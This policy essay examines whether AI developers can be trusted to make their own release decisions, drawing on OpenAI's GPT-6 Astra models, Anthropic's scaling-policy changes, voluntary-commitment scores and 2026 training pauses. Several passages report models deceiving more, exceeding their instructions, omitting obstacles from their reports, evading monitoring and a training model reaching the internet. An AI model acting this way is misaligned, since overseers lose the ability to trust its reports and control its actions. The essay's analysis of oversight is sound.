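The evidence of risk became much stronger after GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI was guessing what strangers might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic had watched Mythos Preview find and exploit real software flaws. But GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the four models for which a published threshold called for the safeguards. OpenAI had no framework with thresholds in 2019, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's framework sets no score for deception. The companies' explicit thresholds alone would have allowed them to release the other three models.

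OpenAI decided on Astra quickly, starting the release 27 days after its first public warning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it reported that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. By 1 September it had concluded that the model was Critical, and two days later it began rolling it out.

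Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Releasing two versions lets a company sell most of a model's abilities while restricting the most dangerous ones, so it gives up much less revenue than Anthropic did by withholding a whole model. But if someone finds a reliable way around the refusals, the public could gain access to the restricted abilities.

The other evidence on Astra was mixed. On one internal test of how safely models operate a computer, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were bad, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI released the model anyway, so a worrying result does not automatically stop a launch.

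OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls this combination potentially dangerous and credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously, but objects to a private company making the choice.

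The framework gave OpenAI grounds to act even without a score for deception. It requires a report on any model that reaches High in a tracked category, covering the risk that the model will cause harm of its own accord. A tendency to deceive weakens several of the arguments OpenAI can make in that report. For instance, a company cannot rely on a model's explanations of its behaviour if the model often misstates what it has done.

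On 18 November OpenAI still said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet its safety standards. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which is also rated Critical for hacking and is its first public model to reach High for speeding up AI research. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Without GPT-6.1's scores for comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI applied a different one.

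Early access served different purposes for GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. GPT-2's research partners studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect its text, while Mythos Preview's partners used it to repair their own software. Delaying wider release gave them time for these repairs, which can reduce the harm a later release does even if a rival soon develops a similar model.

Anthropic's own restriction ended in June, when it released Fable 5 to the public and reserved Mythos 5 for selected defenders. It kept the same split when both models returned after the government's shutdown.

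### Scarcity, publicity and caution

A company may have reasons besides safety to hold a model back. Running a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so a developer without enough might restrict its best model to a few customers and describe the restriction as caution. Warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, because the warning implies that the model is very capable. Critics accused OpenAI of advertising GPT-2 this way.

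A company's motive for withholding a model helps predict its next decision. A company that withholds a dangerous model because it lacks computing power will probably release the next one when it has enough. One that wants attention has little reason to repeat the announcement once it no longer attracts attention.

Commercial pressure lends some support to the sceptical reading. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety in the industry are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors as they seek money from public investors. In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Von Thun was talking mainly about the companies' support for safety laws, but a reputation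 for building dangerously powerful models and handling them responsibly could also help them raise money.

Scarce computing power explains some of the four decisions better than others. It cannot explain GPT-2, because OpenAI was deciding whether to publish weights that other people would run on their own machines. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public in June. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everybody, and the two share one underlying model, so they should cost roughly the same to run. Scarcity doesn't explain the GPT-6 Astra decision either, since OpenAI did not save computing power by offering the model widely and blocking some of its capabilities.

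Anthropic's reasons for the April decision on Mythos Preview are harder to determine. Serving a few dozen organisations takes much less computing power than serving the general public, and Anthropic could have used the following nine weeks to find more capacity as well as to build safeguards. Its stated purpose, giving software makers time for repairs, was sensible on its own terms. Limited capacity and this stated purpose could both have motivated the decision, and the public record does not show which would have been enough alone.

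Commercial interest offers a more mundane explanation for OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work or does things they never asked for, so the company might have shelved the model even if it posed no danger to anyone else. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reports that the company was apologising at the time for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems. Pure publicity is a weaker explanation, because admitting that a new model deceives people more than the old one is a poor way to promote it.

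What a company gives up for a safety measure can help show whether it is acting out of caution or for publicity. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Both measures are a greater sacrifice than issuing a press release, but a pause in training can free computers for paying customers, so the time lost may overstate what OpenAI gave up.

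Safeguards can also worsen a shortage of computing power. If monitoring a model increases the computing power it needs by a fifth, a developer with little to spare may have to delay its release. Neither caution nor scarcity alone would explain such a delay, since the company could have launched sooner with more computers or fewer safeguards.

In other cases, dated internal documents would be the best evidence of whether a company limited a release out of caution or because it lacked computing power. Lack of computing power would look more likely if the company had planned a small launch before it saw the dangerous test results, and caution would look more likely if it had booked enough computing power for a general launch and then cancelled. Records of refused customers would also help, because a company that only lacks capacity can use a waiting list, a usage limit or a higher price, while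 one that fears misuse should turn away unsuitable buyers whatever they offer to pay.

The way a restriction ends can also indicate why the company imposed it. A company that restricted access out of caution should be able to name the safeguard that made release acceptable and show that it failed before and works now. If the company widens access as soon as a new data centre opens, without changing its safeguards, the restriction was probably due to a shortage of computing capacity.

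To test whether developers hold models back for publicity, outsiders would need to check the claimed danger and count the models that companies held back without announcing it. A developer that often delays models quietly is probably not doing it for attention. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to ask for records relevant to whether a company followed its framework. These should include test results and safety reviews, but capacity plans and lists of refused customers may fall outside the audit.

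## Why might developers be the better regulators?

A developer's mixed motives would matter less if it still made better release decisions than a government could. Several analysts, executives and officials believe roughly that developers do, though few of them want each company to be the only judge of its own models.

Most of the academic case concerns soft law. The Federation of American Scientists uses the term for voluntary frameworks, industry codes and companies' internal boards, which encourage good behaviour without legally requiring it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, prefers the term private governance, which he defines in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* as all governing that happens outside formal governments. He insists that it "does not mean industry governance", because other parts of society should have a voice and the state should oversee the private bodies.

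Ball's arguments for this view are the most developed, but several of them support an independent private inspector at least as well as a developer deciding alone. He also has ties to government and industry. He was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, and The Free Press reports that he joined OpenAI in June 2026, after publishing his main work on private governance.

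### They know the model first

By the time anyone else sees a frontier model, its developer has watched it through training and recorded what went wrong. Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only the developer can take primary responsibility for some jobs, including checking training data for security flaws, hardening a model against attempts to get round its safeguards, and watching for illicit use. He also expects officials who know less than a company to end up deferring to it.

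Developers' knowledge is a good reason to give them most of the work, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision, because that knowledge has gaps too. Ball himself writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that nobody knows how to evaluate their safety formally. Outsiders who know less can still find flaws, as UK AISI did in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

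Knowing a model well also doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree that releasing a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. The company's engineers may have produced the best estimate of that risk, but they have no special insight into whether the model's benefits justify it, and the people who use those hospitals have a better claim to a say in that decision.

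### They can act in hours

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long written about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than the rules for it. Wallach and Marchant argue that regulators will usually have no suitable rules in place when a fast-moving technology arrives, and that any they rush out will soon be obsolete, resulting in "no regulation or bad regulation". A developer, by contrast, can start repairing a filter on the day someone finds a way past it.

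Ball thinks governments are slow for a good reason. They can seize property and imprison people, so citizens need to know the rules in advance, and a state that rewrote them every week would be frightening. Private bodies can experiment because they have no such powers.

But writing the rules is the slow part. An official who already has a power can use it in an afternoon, as the Commerce Department did with Fable. The case supports Ball's fear of a government that acts fast without clear rules, but it also shows that companies aren't the only ones that can act quickly.

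A developer can also loosen a safeguard as quickly as it can tighten one. Ball (2026) recalls in *Leviathan Waking* that people liked Fable but broadly thought its safeguards were far too strict. Such complaints give a developer a commercial reason to relax its safeguards.

Speed is a convincing reason to leave daily adjustments to developers, since no regulator could sensibly make them. It matters less for the release decision. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, and Representative Gottheimer's bill would initially give a government reviewer a similar period of 30 days.

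### They control access everywhere

The developer of a hosted model can cut off a user in Lagos as easily as one in Boston. No national regulator has that reach, and Ball expects private governance bodies to work across borders more readily than governments do. Koonin (2026), of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but less feasible to regulate the development of ever more capable systems around the world, because authorities would struggle to verify that everyone was complying.

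A company's reach is wide but covers only its own model. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the government's action against Fable would not help. He argues in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that the problem is the general rise in capabilities, not any one model, and that a real solution needs collective action, which he considers impossible for now. His objection applies equally to a company that restricts its own model. Koonin's verification problem also applies, because Anthropic cannot inspect a foreign laboratory to see whether it is holding back a similar model, and cannot fine it for refusing.

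Developers could try to agree to hold models back, but an agreement between rivals not to sell something can be illegal under competition law, whatever its purpose. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation by industry bodies will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, but treats antitrust law as the central legal limit on it. Ball sees the same legal risk even when companies only share safety information, and wants an intermediary to handle that information. Developers might therefore need the government's permission to agree to hold models back.

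Controlling access to a dangerous model may also distract from fixing the weak computer systems that make it dangerous. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that both restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and draw money and attention away from those fixes. This criticism applies less to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which was meant to get software repaired, than it would to a company that simply kept its model to itself.

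### Early laws may fix mistakes in place

Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst at the R Street Institute, doubts that legislators can write good rules for a technology this varied. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he says one-size-fits-all mandates are unlikely to work. He has since proposed a "learning period", a moratorium on premature AI laws. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is society locking itself into "some suboptimal dynamic" and bringing about the world it wanted to avoid.

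There is evidence for the view that developers may be the better regulators. Many legal thresholds rested on measures such as the computing power used to train a model. Developers then began to get large gains from extra late-stage training. Ball points out that many of those thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock add the example of solar power, which forecasts underestimated for over a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well, but treat leaving it to the market as only one possible answer.

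Ball also objects that a central regulator would give every profession threatened by AI one place to lobby. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could press for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed person check an AI system's work. This is a serious objection to an agency with broad powers over AI products, but a weaker one to an agency that can only decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

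Ball compares much of today's AI policy to debating environmental permits aboard a spacecraft bound for Mars, when the crew has more urgent problems. One reader of his essay replied that permits would soon become urgent if a colonist planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply. This is a good reply because a rule about dangerous hacking ability has little in common with routine paperwork, and we can't use general doubts about regulation to determine which kind a proposal is.

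Having no law can also lead to bad regulation. In his own account of the Fable affair, Ball imagines a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A new medicine puts a few patients in hospital, and the government bans it indefinitely. Within weeks the country has gone from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict. Careful legislation before the crisis might have prevented both errors. Legislators can also limit the damage from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date, as Ball did when he put a three-year limit on the learning period in a bill he drafted in 2025.

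### Governments may punish their opponents

In October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and vice-chair of a White House task force on AI, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). In the same interview, he ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The government had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company limited military use of its models, and Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the two sides were fighting over this in court.

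In a response that month, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the executive can keep a model off the market without meeting fixed criteria or publishing its reasons, and that the company cannot appeal. A president could use this power against a company whose model seemed "too woke" and cite security as the reason. Cato also notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and is also preparing to act against ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice.

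A company can still go to court, though export law limits the review it would get, so Cato overstates that point. The rest of its criticism is persuasive, and anyone who wants to give a regulator power over releases has to answer it.

Cato does not conclude that developers should replace the regulator; it accepts that rules against the dangers of AI are important and asks for equally strong limits on the government. Those limits would have to come from a statute. Several critics of the Fable order also call for legislation. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that Congress should replace ad hoc executive decisions with clear rules, and LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that federal legislation is urgent. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable, condemns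 the order as the "least answerable instrument" the administration had.

Leaving decisions to developers would not remove the danger either. Officials can pressure a company in private even without a statute, and a developer may have political dislikes of its own. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it does not protect a group that a private company refuses to serve. The group can usually go to a rival, which is an advantage over a government ban, but not while only one company has the capability the group needs.

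### Customers, insurers and courts already discipline companies

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on 15 September 2026, in reply to calls for a coordinated slowdown, that laboratories have a strong natural incentive to build agents that follow instructions because nobody wants one that ignores them. He added that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm, according to the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking rivals to do the same. He also wants a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026).

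*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, considers new laws unnecessary. Huang thinks a company should pause when it finds a product unsafe, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Customers punish some failures, and that may have influenced OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra. But the market rewards developers for models that serve their users, including users who intend harm. A criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers would be satisfied with an agent that does exactly what he asks. The bank may not be the developer's customer, and if it isn't, it cannot respond by switching to a competitor.

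Market pressure is also weakest before release. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agrees with Ball that market forces can shape suitable safeguards, but only as long as companies develop AI in a market. If a company keeps a model for its own use, there are no customers to press for safeguards.

Liability protects some of the people the market leaves out. LawAI considers the case for it particularly strong when a product harms third parties, since they had no chance to negotiate terms with the company. But liability is public law, enforced by courts, so it is poor evidence that companies can do without public regulation.

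Ball favours private governance but doubts that liability is the right tool when customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as telephone service. He also estimates that victims receive only about half the money awarded in American injury lawsuits, compared with about 85% under the government's separate scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases settle before trial, so they leave no precedent for other companies to follow.

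The size of the possible harm makes this worse. OpenAI's safety framework is meant to prevent harm that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns and has insured, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing. Insurers could in theory charge careless developers more, but they need a record of past losses to set a price. Ball recalls that uncertain liability in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and aircraft unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Insurers might also refuse to cover a frontier developer however careful it was, and it would then have less reason to be careful.

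### Why a weak government doesn't make developers fit to decide

Even if every criticism of government above is correct, that would not show that developers can do the job. When a town's fire inspector is incompetent, its landlords don't necessarily inspect their own buildings well. They know the buildings better than any inspector, but they also have a reason to overlook problems, because they pay for the repairs.

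*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) distinguishes the two failures. Legislatures and regulators have a "technical deficit" because they struggle to turn legal demands into technical requirements quickly. Relying on industry creates a "democratic deficit" because private companies then make choices about values that accountable public bodies should make. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this criticism of relying on industry comes partly from an insider. More technical skill at Anthropic would not fix the democratic deficit, and officials do not learn how to test a model by being elected.

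The Hugging Face attack shows the gap in the inference. In September, Michael said he did not know what kind of regulation would have stopped it, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He may be right, although a rule requiring outsiders to check how well a company isolates its models during tests might conceivably have done so. But OpenAI did not stop the attack either, even though it knew its models better than anyone, could switch them off and controlled all access to them.

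Developers and regulators tend to make opposite mistakes. A developer bears most of the cost of delaying a model, in lost sales, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release, so it tends to release too early. A regulator gets blamed for a disaster it allowed but gets little credit for a useful product it let through, so it tends to delay too long. Politics can reverse the regulator's bias, as when an administration has promised rapid growth. The developer's bias is usually the more dangerous of the two when the harm can't be undone.

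### Until the law exists, or instead of it?

Most serious defenders of private governance argue that it suits the present. Dean Ball writes that America should rely on it "for now" at least as much as on government rules, and that the state might later write the best private practices into law. He admits that trusting the industry is a risk and asks for transparency rules to hold it to account. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later because the new reasoning models had impressed him.

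Marchant also makes a modest case for soft law. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he borrows Churchill's remark about democracy and suggests that soft law may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Marchant (2023) says these voluntary programmes need to become more effective and credible. Thierer (2025) also wants Congress involved, and told a House committee that it needed to act promptly on a national framework.

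This interim claim is easy to accept in a limited form. When a company finishes a dangerous model and no public body has the power or staff to judge it, the company has to decide whether to release it, and should decide carefully. It is harder to know when the interim ends. The Federation of American Scientists asks whether today's soft law is a first step toward statutes or something the administration means to keep indefinitely. Legislators who believe that companies are managing the risks have less reason to build an agency that could take over. An interim arrangement therefore needs a date or an event that ends it. Ball's change of mind over SB 53 suggests that a clear jump in what models can do could be such an event, and Mythos Preview seems to qualify.

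The permanent version of the argument is that new law is unnecessary. Huang comes closest to saying this, and Zuckerberg argues along similar lines. The Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads* outlines a future network of private institutes that would certify AI under federal oversight and become "more and more private" as the technology matures. The Trump administration's position is less clear, because it rejects new regulation without leaving the decisions to developers. In September Michael preferred enforcing existing laws after something goes wrong to regulating products in advance, and suggested that companies could pause voluntarily. But he also warned against giving a few AI executives too much power, and a month later he was threatening them with export controls.

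Anyone who claims that developers will always be the better regulators would have to show that developers will stay careful when care becomes expensive, and that this will hold for every company that reaches the frontier, including companies that do not exist yet. Developers are able to restrain deployment because they know their systems, can act quickly and control access, but they also need a reason to do it. Market discipline is meant to provide that reason, but it is weakest when the harm is largest and the victims have no connection to the developer.

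Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, have not asked Congress to leave release decisions to developers permanently, although they would be among the main beneficiaries if it did. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in June 2026 alongside the company's legislative proposal on testing frontier models. OpenAI issued its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision. Both companies have an interest in the details of such rules.

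## Do developers keep their own safety rules under pressure?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was assigned to check whether they did, and there was no penalty for breaking a promise.

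In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

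OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company results it describes fit the lower figure. The companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government or had tested their models for every danger on the White House list.

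Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company that guarded its weights well but had good reason not to describe how would still have scored zero. A company could also earn a point for a written policy that its staff ignored, because nobody inspected what companies did. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

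### Promises too vague to break

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a more demanding set of commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, define intolerable levels of risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Publishing a framework is the easiest of these commitments to keep, but eight of the companies had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

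Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that existed. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

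The standard is demanding, and one of the paper's authors helped to devise it, so a score of 18% does not by itself prove that a framework is bad. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is not due to missing science.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks' texts as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. They did not check whether companies followed them, but their findings help explain why compliance is so hard to judge. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its word without ever pausing, so a clean record may mean only that the company promised very little. Anthropic's detailed text gives critics more to check, which is probably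 one reason two of the best-documented disputes concern Anthropic.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The original 2023 text said that the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted the pledge.

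Besides the danger of falling behind less careful rivals, Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it said it could not clearly tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but passing did not prove them dangerous either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic said the federal government had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. Third, it said some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which RAND calls the highest level of protection for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

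GovAI adds that the old pledge discouraged honest measurement, because the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a pause. This is a serious problem for any rule that a company both writes and applies. Removing the pause is one way to solve it, but another would be to let somebody else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

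Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. One commenter on the piece found it odd to read an earlier promise to delay models "if needed" as "unless others are not delaying".

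The blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but says it broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for labs to trust one another and for governments to trust labs.

Karnofsky is right about the wording, but it had changed since 2023. The exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, while the policy's summary still referred to a public commitment. Critics therefore had good reason to expect more of Anthropic than the policy strictly required.

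Version 3.0 also raised the threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Earlier in February, Anthropic had found it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. The new threshold is a model that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises to make such a case for a model that reaches it, and only recommends that the whole industry do so.

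None of this broke a rule in force at the time. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, and it did not weaken its existing safeguards. But anyone who had relied on the pledge lost that assurance before the company had to show whether it would make large sacrifices to keep its word.

Anthropic does not always give way under pressure. On the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic refused. Its refusal put one customer's business at risk, but it could have lost its place at the frontier if it had stopped development alone.

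Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with published safety goals, and it grades its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success in October 2026. The company had promised to build an internal method that could defeat its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find flaws, and it reported finishing almost three months early. This suggests that Anthropic takes the goals seriously, but a goal of this kind does not require it to give up a launch.

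### The missing risk discussion

Anthropic may have broken version 3.0 of its safety rules six weeks after it took effect. According to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online forum post, the company published its analysis of Mythos Preview too late.

The charge relies on section 3.1 of the policy. If Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those covered in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

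Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and published its risk discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. By then, many of the launch partners had been using the model for several weeks. The system card cited the rule on public deployment as the reason for the discussion, although the model was still not on general sale. The post argues that if giving the model to selected organisations on 7 April was a public deployment, so was giving it to launch partners weeks earlier.

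One commenter thought "public deployment" more naturally meant that the general public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic did not yet have to provide the discussion, and the paragraph in the system card may have been left over from an earlier plan. Others replied that Anthropic had itself invoked the rule and should not switch to a narrower reading once somebody objected.

The 30-day deadline is even less clear. Anthropic judged the risk from the model acting on its own to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The policy does not define "significant" or say how soon after internal deployment the company must make its determination. If Anthropic made that determination on 9 March or later, it met the deadline.

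The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and that the 30-day case is uncertain. Both conclusions seem about right, though the first depends heavily on one paragraph in the system card. Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly. The possible harm was modest, a delay of some weeks in publishing a document, and the post calls much of the dispute nitpicking. Its main concern is that a company that cannot follow a simple checklist may do worse with harder decisions.

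California's SB 53 avoids part of this ambiguity because its definition of deployment covers restricted releases. Anthropic could have used that definition in its policy. GovAI notes that an outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. Such a review could settle the question, but the reviewer would have to decide what Anthropic's own terms "public" and "significant" mean.

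### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's duty to halt development of a Critical model also depends on when the company concludes that the model is Critical. Its August 2026 pause came after its first warning about GPT-6 Astra but before it concluded that the model was Critical for hacking. The pause covered only reinforcement learning, not all further development.

If OpenAI had not yet reached its conclusion, the rule did not apply and the pause went further than the framework required. If the evidence already met the threshold at the time of the first warning, the pause may have fallen short of the framework. As with Mythos Preview, outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, because the company decides when its duty begins.

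The older White House scores give a more even comparison. OpenAI missed five of the 30 points, including those for reporting its models' limitations and for detecting insider threats. Google scored lower overall but was one of only two companies to get the point for giving its trust and safety team real authority, which OpenAI and Anthropic both missed. Google's position on pausing resembles Anthropic's. The head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

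Meta scored zero for protecting model weights. Secrecy mattered less to Meta because it was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, but its promise also covered unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Such generous scoring probably made several companies look better than they were. In 2026, Meta did accept a real delay with its Muse agent.

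xAI, Elon Musk's company, has no score because it did not sign the White House promises. Even perfect compliance by the signatories would have put no limit on xAI.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also did more than their written rules clearly required. OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted profitable work in 2026, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of the interruptions came after something had gone wrong.

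| When | Developer | What stopped | For how long | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | AI agents had hacked outside organisations |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack, then signs of Critical hacking ability |
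| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had got limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models, and pretraining of the next one | Six weeks for pretraining | Criticism from the AI safety community had grown |

The first three pauses are evidence that developers will stop when their systems visibly misbehave. They are weaker evidence that a developer would stop because of a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about. By August, OpenAI had to answer to the victim of a real attack as well as to officials and its own staff. Continuing as before could have hurt the company more than losing two weeks of training. The test results on Astra also contributed to the August pause, but it is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have paused without the attack.

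Timing may also have made pausing easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. This fits Anthropic's argument that restraint is more realistic when rivals also exercise it.

Anthropic's November pause is the best example of a developer showing restraint without a recent accident to prompt it. Scripps News reports that Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also under pressure from mounting criticism by the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not treat the pause as a disaster that day, though the company still gave up or postponed sales.

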